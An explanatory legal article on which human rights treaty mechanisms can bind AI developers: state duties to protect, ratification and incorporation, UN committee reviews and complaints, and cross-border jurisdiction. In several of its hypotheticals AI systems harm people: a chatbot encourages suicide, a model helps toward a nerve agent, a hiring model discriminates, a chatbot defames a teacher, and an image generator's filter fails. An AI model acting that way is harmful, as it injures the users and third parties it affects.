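# Which human rights treaty mechanisms can bind advanced AI developers

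## What it means for a treaty to bind a company

Human rights treaties are written agreements in which states promise one another to secure certain rights for the people under their power. The two broadest are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, both of which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The UN Human Rights Office counts nine core treaties. According to its figures, cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), every UN member has ratified at least one, and about 80 percent of countries have ratified four or more.

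Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. None of them can be a party to these treaties, because the treaties are open only to states and, in rare cases, to bodies such as the European Union.

AI developers' work can still affect the rights that human rights treaties protect. Developers train models on text and images full of personal information, which engages the right to privacy. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or helps an attacker build a weapon engages the right to life. A developer's rules on what its model will write affect freedom of expression, and an employer who ranks job applicants with a model may discriminate by sex or race without meaning to. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is relevant when minors confide in chatbots or when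 people use image generators to make sexual images of children. Rights at work concern employees whom software replaces and people who label training data for low pay.

A rule binds a company when a body with authority over the company can order it to act, stop or pay, and can enforce the order. By that test, a human rights treaty binds an AI developer only when a state makes the treaty's obligations enforceable against it.

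### Why the duties fall on states

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Human rights treaties are also agreements between states, but they benefit individuals, who are not parties to them. *General Comment No. 31* (2004), issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), explains that individuals hold the rights and that each state party also owes performance to every other state party. Companies are not parties to these treaties, so they have not taken on these obligations by agreement.

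A state usually signs a treaty before it agrees to be bound by it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs subject to ratification has not yet accepted the treaty's obligations, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. The time in between lets the government win approval at home and pass any necessary legislation. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the treaty "accedes" to it, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

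A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it, because most multilateral treaties first need a set number of ratifications. A ratifying state can also file a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or it would defeat the treaty's purpose. The signing of a new convention is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed for a developer.

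### How a treaty enters national law

A state that ratifies a treaty takes on obligations to other states, but constitutions differ on whether domestic courts can apply the treaty. In the Netherlands and France, courts can apply a ratified treaty directly where its provisions are precise enough. In the United Kingdom, courts generally cannot do so until Parliament passes a statute bringing the treaty into domestic law.

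In Britain, treaties don't take effect in the courts by themselves, because the government can make them without an Act of Parliament and ministers could otherwise change the law alone. Tan (2025), in *R (Al-Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary*, discusses a recent test of this rule. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing exports of parts for F-35 aircraft. The government's own licensing criteria included respect for the UK's international obligations, and Al-Haq argued that this commitment gave the court a "domestic foothold" from which to apply the treaties. The judges rejected the argument in June 2025. Tan approves of their decision and would abandon the foothold idea altogether.

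In January 2026 the same court, with the same presiding judge, dismissed a claim by the American Federation of Musicians and others against the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, again over treaties that Parliament had not turned into statute. The Administrative Court Blog's *Clearing the path to disavow the EOG principle* (2026) interprets the judgment as making it easier for a higher court to permanently reject this way of relying on such treaties in court. If that happens, a ministerial policy paper that promises AI rules in line with UN treaties will give an English court very little to enforce. The European Convention on Human Rights is in a stronger position because the Human Rights Act 1998 gives it effect in UK law.

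US law probably matters most for AI, because many of the leading developers are American. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, explains that the president may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the Senate consent, and that many treaty provisions are "non-self-executing". Such provisions bind the United States internationally, but nobody can rely on them in an American court until Congress passes legislation to implement them.

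A state remains responsible under international law even if its courts cannot apply a treaty directly. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that states may give effect to the ICCPR in their own way, and does not require them to make it directly applicable in court. But it requires them to change any national law that conflicts with the treaty, and it does not accept constitutional arrangements, federal structure or political difficulty as defences. A state can therefore clearly breach a treaty that nobody inside the country can enforce.

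### The duty to protect

UN practice divides a state's human rights obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. A University of Michigan guide to human rights standards gives the UN Human Rights Office's definitions. The duty to respect means not interfering with a right, so a police force that uses a model to track peaceful protesters breaches this duty. The duty to protect means guarding people against abuses, including those by private parties. The duty to fulfil means taking positive steps to help people enjoy their rights, such as funding an office that helps them contest automated decisions.

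Human rights treaties affect companies mainly through the state's duty to protect people from harm by private parties. The central text is paragraph 8 of General Comment 31, where the UN Human Rights Committee says that the ICCPR's obligations lack "direct horizontal effect", meaning that one private party cannot hold another to them under international law. However, a state meets its own obligations in full only if it also protects people against "acts committed by private persons or entities". A state may violate the treaty by permitting such acts, or by failing to exercise due diligence to "prevent, punish, investigate or redress the harm".

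Due diligence here is a standard of conduct, so a state is responsible for its own failures, not for every harm an AI company causes. It fails, for example, if it has no privacy law that covers chatbots, or if it has one and ignores every complaint. The Committee's examples from 2004 fit AI rather well: states must protect privacy by law, and must protect people from discrimination in ordinary matters such as work and housing.

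A general comment is a committee's interpretation and, as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) notes, is not formally binding. Paragraph 8 has wide support all the same. John Ruggie, whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to study business and human rights, surveyed the field in the UN Human Rights Council's *Business and Human Rights* (2007) and found that the UN treaty committees unanimously read the treaties as requiring states to regulate abuses by businesses and to provide ways of judging them. Some treaties come close to naming companies. The 1965 convention on racial discrimination obliges states to prohibit discrimination by "any persons, group or organization", and the 1979 convention on discrimination against women mentions enterprises. (Ruggie went on to write the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011 and which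 are not legally binding.)

The duty has two weaknesses. First, Ruggie found that the committees tend not to specify exactly what a state must do, though they generally recommend legislation and judicial remedies. A government can therefore argue that light rules for AI are enough. Second, the duty's reach abroad is uncertain. General Comment 31 covers people in a state's territory and people within its "power or effective control" elsewhere, but it is hard to say that a user in Nairobi is within the power of the United States because a Californian company runs the chatbot. In 2007 Ruggie read the committees' guidance as allowing but not requiring states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad, though some committees were already urging them to do so.

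### Whether companies owe duties of their own

Most international lawyers hold that companies owe no direct duties under human rights treaties. *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* (Vázquez, 2005) gives the standard account. International law nearly always addresses corporate conduct by requiring states to regulate it. Only a few norms apply directly to private actors, chiefly those on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. Even when private conduct puts a state in breach, it is the state that is held responsible. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and the authorities endorsed the seizure, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible, not the militants. By the same logic, a developer that exercised governmental powers for a state might make that state liable without becoming liable itself.

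Ruggie found no direct duties on companies in the treaty texts. Several treaties mention the duties of individuals in their preambles, which are not binding, but their operative articles do not explicitly address the question. He thought the conventions of the International Labour Organization offered the best logical case for direct duties, since their subject is employers, but concluded that "logic alone does not make law". States had also recently had a chance to create such duties. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved draft Norms that set out human rights obligations for companies. Business groups objected, and in April 2004 its parent body, the UN Commission on Human Rights, shelved the Norms for further study.

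Vázquez sees practical as well as doctrinal problems with direct duties on companies. If an international body could enforce these duties, states would resist them because they would lose control over compliance. Without such a body, companies would probably ignore the duties, which would not help victims and would damage respect for international law generally.

*In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law* (López Latorre, 2020) makes the opposing case. Companies already have partial legal personality in international law. They can sue governments under investment treaties and bring claims to the European Court of Human Rights, so it is awkward to maintain that they can hold rights under international law but not duties. López Latorre also distinguishes the existence of a duty from its enforcement, and reads Vázquez as conflating them. History gives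 this distinction some support, since international law made individuals responsible for piracy and slavery when only national courts could try them.

The remaining argument is that if human rights come from the dignity of each person, they apply morally to anyone able to violate them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls this the "interactionist" view, under which duties may fall directly on the people who develop new technologies, and contrasts it with an "institutionalist" view, under which duties fall first on states. Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, read the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the interactionist spirit when he wrote that its appeal to "every organ of society" excluded "no company, no market, no cyberspace". Ruggie agreed with Henkin about the Declaration's moral reach but denied that this made it legally binding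 on companies.

One arbitration went further than most courts have toward holding companies bound by human rights law. *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2018), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes how shareholders in a Buenos Aires water company claimed compensation from Argentina for measures it took in its 2001–2002 economic crisis. Argentina counterclaimed that the shareholders had invested too little and so violated the human right to water. In December 2016 the tribunal rejected the idea that companies cannot be subjects of international law, and suggested that a duty to refrain from violating rights could apply to private parties immediately. But it dismissed the counterclaim because it found no rule that obliged an investor to supply water. Argentina could bring the counterclaim only because the shareholders had started the case, under a treaty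 with an unusually broad disputes clause, so an AI developer that never sues a state would not face one.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that businesses have "obligations and responsibilities". But Sarah Dorman, Monica Iyer and Kelsey Jost-Creegan point out in *Corporations, Climate, and the Court* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the opinion works mainly by requiring states to regulate them.

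López Latorre replies well to the majority on the narrow point that the lack of a court does not prove that there is no duty. The reply changes little in practice, because López Latorre concedes that businesses' duties are currently limited and depend wholly on states to implement and enforce them. The argument is most useful to a national judge deciding how far to read treaty standards into a company's duties under local law. The UN committee on economic and social rights observes in *ICESCR General Comment No 24* that some jurisdictions already let individuals bring claims directly against businesses over these rights.

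### From treaty to company

A treaty usually binds a company through a state that is party to it, a statute or court that applies its standard to companies, an order, and a penalty for disobeying that order. Suppose a developer trains a model on messages it copied from the web, and the model repeats a patient's diagnosis to strangers who ask about her. Article 17 of the ICCPR protects privacy.

The path can fail at the treaty itself if the patient's country has signed but not ratified it, or has filed a reservation to the relevant article. Even if the country is a party, its parliament may not have passed a privacy law that covers the developer. The country is then in breach, but in a system like Britain's the patient has no claim to bring in court. If a privacy law does exist, it may apply only to companies with an office in the country, which this developer lacks. If the law does cover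 the developer, the regulator may find for the patient but have power only to order the company to delete the copied messages, while the trained model can still reproduce the diagnosis. If the regulator can impose a fine, the developer may decline to pay it. If the developer has no assets in the country to seize, the regulator must ask a foreign court for help, and that court may refuse.

### Five questions for any mechanism

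UN committees, data protection authorities and national courts each act at some point along this path, and answering the same five questions shows how far each one reaches.

- On whom does the duty fall? In a treaty it is nearly always the state. A statute can place it on the developer.
- Who can start the procedure? It may be an injured user, a regulator, another state, or only the monitoring body itself.
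- What can the body order? Some bodies can only recommend. Others can award damages, impose a fine or take a product off the market.
- What makes the company comply? A fine that a court will collect is one answer, and bad publicity is a much weaker one.
- Does the mechanism reach training and internal use, or only released products?

When a law's duties begin matters more for AI than for most industries. A developer can copy the personal data of millions of people, train a model on it and use the model internally before any customer sees it. A law whose duties begin when a company places a product on the market does not cover any of this, whereas a law on the collection of personal data applies from the first copy.

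## Which human rights treaties apply where AI developers are based

A company's home state is the one where it is based, and a host state is one where its products or operations affect people. Host states must protect people on their territory from foreign companies too, so France must protect its residents from an American chatbot regardless of which treaties the United States has ratified. But the home state usually has more power over a developer, because the offices, senior staff and most of the money are there.

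Most of the best-known developers of large general-purpose models are based in eight states. In the table, a year alone is the year the state ratified or acceded to the treaty, and the last column covers complaints under the five UN treaties shown.

| Home state and main developers | ICCPR | Economic and social covenant | Children's convention | Women's convention | Racial discrimination convention | European Convention | Individual complaints |
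|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 1992 | signed 1977 | signed 1995 | signed 1980 | 1994 | no | none |
| China: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | signed 1998 | 2001 | 1992 | 1980 | 1981 | no | none |
| United Kingdom: Google DeepMind (American parent) | 1976 | 1976 | 1991 | 1986 | 1969 | 1951 | women's convention |
| France: Mistral | 1980 | 1980 | 1990 | 1983 | 1971 | 1974 | all five |
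| Canada: Cohere | 1976 | 1976 | 1991 | 1981 | 1970 | no | ICCPR, women's convention |
| South Korea: Naver, LG AI Research | 1990 | 1990 | 1991 | 1984 | 1978 | no | ICCPR, women's and racial discrimination conventions |
| Israel: AI21 Labs | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | 1979 | no | none |
| United Arab Emirates: Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | no | no | 1997 | 2004 | 1974 | no | none |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR) lists the United States as a party and China as a signatory that has not ratified in the 28 years since it signed. The database's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* lists China as a party and the United States as a signatory that has not ratified. Because China has not ratified the ICCPR, it has no general treaty duty to protect the privacy of people on the mainland from DeepSeek,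 though the ICCPR does apply in Hong Kong and Macao. Children are an exception because China is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has an article on privacy.

Only the racial discrimination convention has all eight home states as parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*. So when a hiring model marks down applicants of one race, it causes one of the few AI harms addressed by a treaty that all eight have accepted.

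People can complain to the committee that monitors a treaty only if the state has separately accepted the complaints procedure, which for the ICCPR means ratifying an extra protocol, as FIDH's *Human Rights mechanisms and competence of treaty bodies* explains. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists 116 parties, including France, Canada and South Korea. Britain has not joined that protocol, but it accepts complaints under the conventions on women and on disability (Northeastern University School of Law, 2020), and people in Britain can also go to the European Court of Human Rights. France accepts every procedure, but its reservation stops the UN Human Rights Committee from taking a matter that another international body has already examined, so a French user who loses in the European Court cannot then complain to the Committee.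 Complaints under all these procedures are made against the state, not the developer.

### The United States

Most of the largest developers are American, so the terms on which the United States joined these treaties matter more than anything else in the table. In *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1992), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended that the Senate consent to the ICCPR with five reservations, five understandings, four declarations and a proviso.

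The most important of these is the declaration that articles 1 to 27, which contain all the rights, are not self-executing, so courts cannot enforce them without a further law from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Men working for US drug agents had abducted Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, and taken him to Texas. He argued, among other things, that his detention was arbitrary under the ICCPR. The Court answered that the United States had ratified the covenant on the understanding that it would not create obligations enforceable in federal courts. *Alvarez-Machain II* (2005), a law review article on the case, criticises the Court for giving no reasoning and citing no authority on this point. Lower courts have still followed the ruling.

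The declaration does not change the United States' obligations to other states. *Non-Self-Executing Treaty* explains this about the identical declaration on the racial discrimination convention. The United States could therefore still be in breach of article 17 if Congress left privacy harms by chatbots entirely unregulated.

Some of the other US conditions on the ICCPR affect AI more directly. Article 20 requires countries to prohibit advocacy of racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The United States reserved the right not to restrict speech that its Constitution protects, so it has no treaty duty to ban a model that writes such propaganda. It also stated its understanding that state and local governments would carry out the covenant in matters under their own jurisdiction. This leaves a good deal of the implementation to legislatures such as California's, which have no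 part in ratifying treaties.

When the United States ratified the racial discrimination convention in 1994, it refused any obligation to regulate private conduct beyond what its own Constitution and laws already require. This weakens its duty under the convention to protect people from discrimination by companies. Federal law prohibits racial discrimination by employers, but if Congress narrowed that law, the convention as the United States accepted it would not require Congress to restore it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage one race in effect, which is how hiring models usually discriminate.

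The United States has signed but not ratified the economic and social covenant, the conventions on children and women, and the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities. The *Convention on the Rights of the Child* has 196 parties, and the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it. The argument that a government must protect workers whom software replaces therefore has no basis in US treaty obligations. The same is true, with one exception, of the argument that it must protect children who use chatbots. Domestic law gives some protection, including a federal statute that limits how companies collect data from children under 13, but Congress and the states can repeal such laws.

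### The protocol on the sale of children

The exception is the Optional Protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography, which the UN General Assembly adopted in May 2000. It is open even to states that have only signed the main convention, so the United States could ratify it in December 2002. The other seven states in the table are also parties.

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child (Optional Protocol)* requires each party to make certain acts crimes, including producing, distributing and selling sexual images of children, and to punish attempts and complicity. Under article 3(4), each state must also take measures, "where appropriate" and subject to its national law, to make "legal persons", which include companies, liable for the same offences. This liability may be criminal, civil or administrative.

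A state whose law does not recognise corporate crime can rely on regulatory fines, and the words "where appropriate" let it judge when even those are needed. A United Nations paper for its crime commission (2014) nevertheless reads the paragraph as requiring states to establish some form of accountability. That seems the better reading, since the paragraph would have no effect if states could choose to have no form of company liability. King and Vallely devote a paper to whether lawmakers should use this approach in other settings.

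Whether the protocol covers AI-generated abuse material depends on its definition, which Scotland has copied into its own law in *The UNCRC requirements*. The definition covers "any representation, by whatever means," of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. That includes an image that a user makes from a photograph of a real schoolgirl. It is less clear whether it includes an image of a child who does not exist, because the protocol is meant to protect actual children and "child" may mean only a real one.

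The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child favours the wider reading. Its 2019 guidelines on the protocol recommend that criminal law cover realistic images of non-existent children. ECPAT's *Explanatory Report to the Guidelines regarding the implementation of the Optional Protocol* (2021) describes them as the committee's first guidelines for any treaty it monitors. The guidelines are not binding, and American law matches them only in part. In April 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show minors, on free speech grounds. Congress replaced it in 2003 with narrower offences, covering computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child and images that are legally obscene.

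If a user asks an image generator for such a picture and the filter fails, the user has committed an offence, but the developer may not have. Although the company's servers produced and sent the image, criminal law in most countries requires knowledge or intent, and the company can argue that it had neither. Civil or administrative liability can rest on carelessness, such as releasing a generator without testing it for this. These weaker kinds of liability, which article 3(4) permits, are therefore probably more useful against a developer than criminal liability.

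The protocol mostly does not cover abuse images in training data. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The protocol requires states to punish possession only when the purpose is to produce, distribute or sell the images, and a developer that copied them by accident had no such purpose. National laws against possession are often stricter.

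### When a home state must control its companies abroad

The protocol on the sale of children requires a state to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, but only permits it to prosecute its nationals for offences committed elsewhere. UN committees have since argued that home states have greater obligations, and the strength of their claims varies by treaty.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has made the broadest claim. Its General Comment 24 (2017) notes that the economic and social covenant contains no clause limiting a state's duties to its own territory. The Committee concluded that a state must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies it can control, including any company incorporated or with its principal place of business in its territory. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take reasonable measures against a harm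 it could have foreseen. Read literally, the comment requires China to take steps if a Chinese developer's software causes mass unlawful dismissals in Indonesia. The United States has no such duty under the covenant because it never ratified it.

Paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life under the ICCPR, is the relevant text for American developers. The Committee wrote that states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, respect the right to life of people abroad when the effect on them is "direct and reasonably foreseeable". Training a model in California is an activity on American territory. If the developer knows from its own tests that the model gives usable help with making a nerve agent and releases it anyway, a resulting death abroad is arguably foreseeable. Whether it is direct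 is more doubtful, because someone else has to decide to kill. The effect is closer to direct when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user abroad to kill themselves. Paragraph 22 does not cover privacy, expression or discrimination.

The Committee has been cautious in applying this idea. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinians brought a complaint against Canada over two Canadian-registered companies that had built housing in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair rights abroad, but it declared the complaint inadmissible because the complainants had not sufficiently shown how Canada's duties, the companies' actions and the harm were connected. Someone complaining about a foreign AI developer would probably have the same trouble and have less information about what happened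 inside the company.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. This covers emissions from AI data centres. The opinion is relevant to other AI harms only by analogy, because the Court was applying the law on environmental harm and largely left open how far human rights treaties extend beyond a state's borders. Advisory opinions are not binding, though states and courts take them seriously.

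Several home states reject the wider duty. The United States relies on article 2 of the ICCPR, in which each party promises to secure rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". It argues that a person must meet both conditions, so under this reading a user in Nairobi has no rights against it under the covenant. The Committee treats either condition as enough, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice also held that the covenant can apply to what a state does outside its territory. The British government has said that states have no general obligation to regulate what their companies do overseas, though they may choose to. Canada argued in the *Yassin* case that the complainants were outside its jurisdiction.

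These textual arguments reflect a concern that the United States would infringe Kenya's sovereignty by policing American companies there. The concern is serious for a mine or a factory, but less so for an AI model, because the home state can regulate training and testing within its own territory. It becomes serious again when the home state controls what the model may say, because an American rule on political speech would then apply to Kenyan users too. Under current law, the American position on the ICCPR is a minority view, but no body can force the United States to give it up.

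### What the United States did in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it has the means to carry out this duty, whether or not it owes it. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, before that framework was in operation, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS reported that the government acted over possible security risks. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic brought the models back on July 1.

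The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary licensing regime, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the system was "opaque, almost vibes-based".

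The Commerce Department bound Anthropic in the full sense, because it had authority over the company, gave an order that took effect worldwide, and could impose heavy penalties under export law. This makes it hard for the United States to maintain that it cannot control what its developers' products do abroad. But the order's purpose was national security, not human rights. People harmed by a model could not have asked for it, and its immediate effect on foreign users was to cut them off. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor means of compensating victims or making a developer correct a discriminatory model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check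 whether the administration considers harm to people abroad in its decisions.

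## UN treaty committees: reviews and individual complaints

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, that monitors how states carry it out. A government that leaves its AI developers unregulated may have to explain this to a committee in Geneva. The committees deal only with states, so a developer never appears before them, even if its conduct is the whole subject of the discussion.

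### State reports and follow-up

Every party to a treaty must report regularly on what it has done to comply, usually every four or five years, though the UN Human Rights Committee now works on an eight-year cycle. Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* describes a simplified procedure in which the committee sends its questions first and the state's answers serve as the report. Campaign groups send in their own reports, so a group worried about companion chatbots can get the subject onto the agenda. The committee then questions a government delegation in public and publishes "concluding observations", a list of concerns and recommendations.

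The Human Rights Committee also picks a few urgent recommendations, asks the state to report back on them within three years, and grades the reply. It last reviewed the United States in October 2023, so the next full review is due in 2031, by which time developers will have released and replaced several generations of AI models.

A state that does nothing faces little more than reminders and criticism. Valiente's *Contra el derecho internacional* (2024) gives the example of Paraguay, which in 2024 still owed reports to three committees, one due in 2018 and two in 2020. Its officials attended a review by the Committee on the Rights of the Child that May but left some awkward questions unanswered. A committee can review a state without its report, but it cannot fine the state or suspend it from the treaty.

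### The periodic review by other states

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, runs a separate procedure called the Universal Periodic Review, which examines every UN member about every five years, whichever treaties the state has ratified. Other governments question the state for three and a half hours and make recommendations, and the state announces which ones it supports. The standards include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers privacy and work. Governments can therefore press China on privacy, although it has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States on workers' rights, although it has not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

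The procedure relies on the state taking part. The United States announced in August 2025 that it would not take part in its own review, and on November 7 it sent no delegation. Israel also missed its review in January 2013, but it attended a rescheduled one that October. The Council may address "persistent non-cooperation" under its rules, but they don't specify what it may do. UPR Info (2026), a group that follows the procedure, reports on a meeting where diplomats discussed using the review to support the struggling committees. That could lead to an AI recommendation being repeated in a second forum, but neither forum can enforce it.

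### General comments and inquiries

A committee writes general comments on its own initiative. This usually takes a year or two, and the committee publishes a draft for governments and the public to criticise before it adopts the final text. States need not respond to it. General comments matter mainly when the committee later applies them in reviews and complaints, or when national judges cite them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that it gave "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the ICCPR. In 2021 the Court declined to follow the racial discrimination committee's interpretation of the convention that committee monitors, so a court can reject the interpretation in a general comment.

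Some committees can also open a confidential inquiry when they receive reliable information about grave or systematic violations. The women's and children's committees have this power over states that accept it, but the Human Rights Committee does not have it. Anyone can send the information, including groups that represent no particular victim, so an inquiry would suit a case in which a chatbot does a small amount of harm to each of millions of people. But inquiries are slow. Campaigners asked the women's committee to look into abortion law in Northern Ireland in December 2010, and its report came out in 2018.

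### Individual complaints

A person who believes that a state has violated their rights can complain to the relevant committee if the state accepts such complaints. Most home states of large AI developers accept them only under some treaties or not at all. The person must first have tried the national courts, unless those are ineffective or unreasonably slow (the "exhaustion of domestic remedies" rule). The committee considers written arguments from both sides and then issues its decision, called its "Views".

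Views are not binding in the way a court judgment is. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *International Human Rights Complaints*, Canada considers adverse views carefully and in good faith but does not regard them as binding under international law. Many governments take the same position. The Human Rights Committee gives views more weight, reasoning that a state that has joined the complaints procedure has also promised, under the ICCPR itself, to provide a remedy for violations.

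### Pesticides in Paraguay

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019) is the clearest example of a committee holding a state responsible for what companies did. The complainants were small farmers in Colonia Yerutí, a settlement surrounded by industrial soybean farms. Paraguayan law required a 100-metre strip between sprayed fields and homes, but the farms planted right up to the houses. The residents complained to the authorities every planting season and never received a reply.

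In January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, who was 26, fell ill with vomiting and fever and died on the way to hospital. Doctors admitted 22 of his neighbours with similar symptoms. Inspectors found banned pesticides in the family's well. In April a local court held that the state had failed to protect the residents and ordered the environment ministry and the plant health service to enforce the rules. The spraying continued. Prosecutors charged seven residents of the settlement, who said their plots were far smaller than the neighbouring plantations, but never the owners of the two large farms next to the victims. They requested an autopsy four times, but nobody performed one.

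The family complained to the Committee in September 2013. The Committee forwarded the complaint to Paraguay in March 2016 and decided it in July 2019. Paraguay argued that the ICCPR does not protect the environment and that its criminal investigation was still open. The Committee replied that the complaint concerned life, privacy and the home, and that an investigation with no real progress after eight years was no reason to wait.

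The Committee found that Paraguay had violated the rights to life, to privacy, family and home, and to an effective remedy. Paraguay was responsible because the danger was foreseeable, officials had known about the spraying for years, and they had not enforced the country's own laws. The Committee also dealt with the missing evidence in a way that helps victims, since it may accept the complainant's account where only the state has the relevant information and offers no satisfactory explanation.

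The Committee told Paraguay to investigate properly, punish those responsible, compensate the victims in full and prevent similar violations. Paraguay was to report within 180 days and publicise the decision in a newspaper. The Committee set no amount of compensation and made no demands of the farm companies.

Paraguay has done very little. A UN expert's report to the UN Human Rights Council (2023) found that it had not fully complied. Valiente, whose organisation helped represent the family, reported no progress on reparation by late 2024. The UN Human Rights Committee took from September 2014 to July 2021 to decide a second complaint, from the nearby Indigenous community of Campo Agua'ẽ, and what followed was similar. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Report on Follow-Up to Views* (2023), Paraguay pointed to inspections, corrective measures and a new criminal case,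 while the community's lawyer said that conditions had worsened and that officials had not contacted its members.

### The same steps for an AI harm

Suppose a chatbot run by an American company falsely tells anyone who asks about a teacher in Winnipeg that she was convicted of assaulting a pupil. Article 17 of the ICCPR protects reputation as well as privacy, and Canada accepts complaints under that treaty. The teacher writes to the developer, which adds a filter that stops working with the next version of the model. She must then complain to Canada's privacy commissioner and go to court before she can turn to the Committee. If a court awards her damages and the developer pays, she has her remedy and no longer needs the Committee.

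She has a good case before the Committee only if Canada fails her roughly as Paraguay failed the farmers. For example, Canadian law might not cover the chatbot, or the regulator might have received hundreds of similar complaints and done nothing. If a Canadian court hears her claim and rejects it for sound reasons, the Committee is unlikely to reopen the claim, because it normally leaves questions of fact and national law to national courts.

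Evidence would be harder to get than in Paraguay. The teacher needs the developer's logs and test results, and Canada may truthfully say that it has never seen them. The Committee developed its approach to missing evidence for cases where a state holds information and does not share it. Her best argument is probably that Canada gave its regulator no power to obtain the records, and the Committee could still ask why.

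If she wins, the Committee will ask Canada to compensate her and improve its law. Canadian taxpayers would pay unless Canada recovered the money from the company. If her case took as long as the Paraguayan one, the Committee would decide it almost six years after her complaint, on top of the years in the Canadian courts, and long after the developer had retired the model.

### Harm across borders

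Most people who use American or Chinese models live in other countries, so it matters whether they can complain against the developer's home state. The UN Human Rights Committee first faced this question about companies in *Yassin v. Canada* (*Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)*, 2017). Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, complained that two companies registered in Quebec had built an Israeli settlement on village land. Quebec's courts had declined to hear their claim, ruling that another forum was more appropriate.

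The Committee thought that a home state sometimes has a duty to control its companies abroad, particularly when the alleged violations are as serious as these. But the connection with Canada was thin. The Quebec court had found that the companies were incorporated there only for Israeli tax reasons and had no assets in Canada. The villagers had also not shown what rules Canada applied to the companies, whether it could effectively regulate them, or what it could have known about the consequences. The Committee therefore declared the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether Canada had done anything wrong.

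Two members, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, agreed with the result but thought the Committee should have explained its test. They would ask whether the state could effectively regulate the company, and whether it knew of the company's activities and their foreseeable consequences. A frontier AI developer with its headquarters, engineers and money in its home state would satisfy the first condition much more easily than the two Quebec companies did. Published safety tests would help show that the state knew what the developer was doing and what could result.

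The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021) in *Sacchi v. Argentina* went further on jurisdiction. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained in September 2019 that Argentina and four other states had done too little about climate change. According to CRIN's summary, the Committee borrowed a test from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. A child abroad comes under a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the source of the pollution and there is a causal link to the harm. The children satisfied this test at the admissibility stage, according to the Climate Litigation Database, because the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The Committee still rejected the complaint because the children had not tried the Argentine courts. They doubted those courts would help, but the Committee does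 not accept doubt alone as an excuse.

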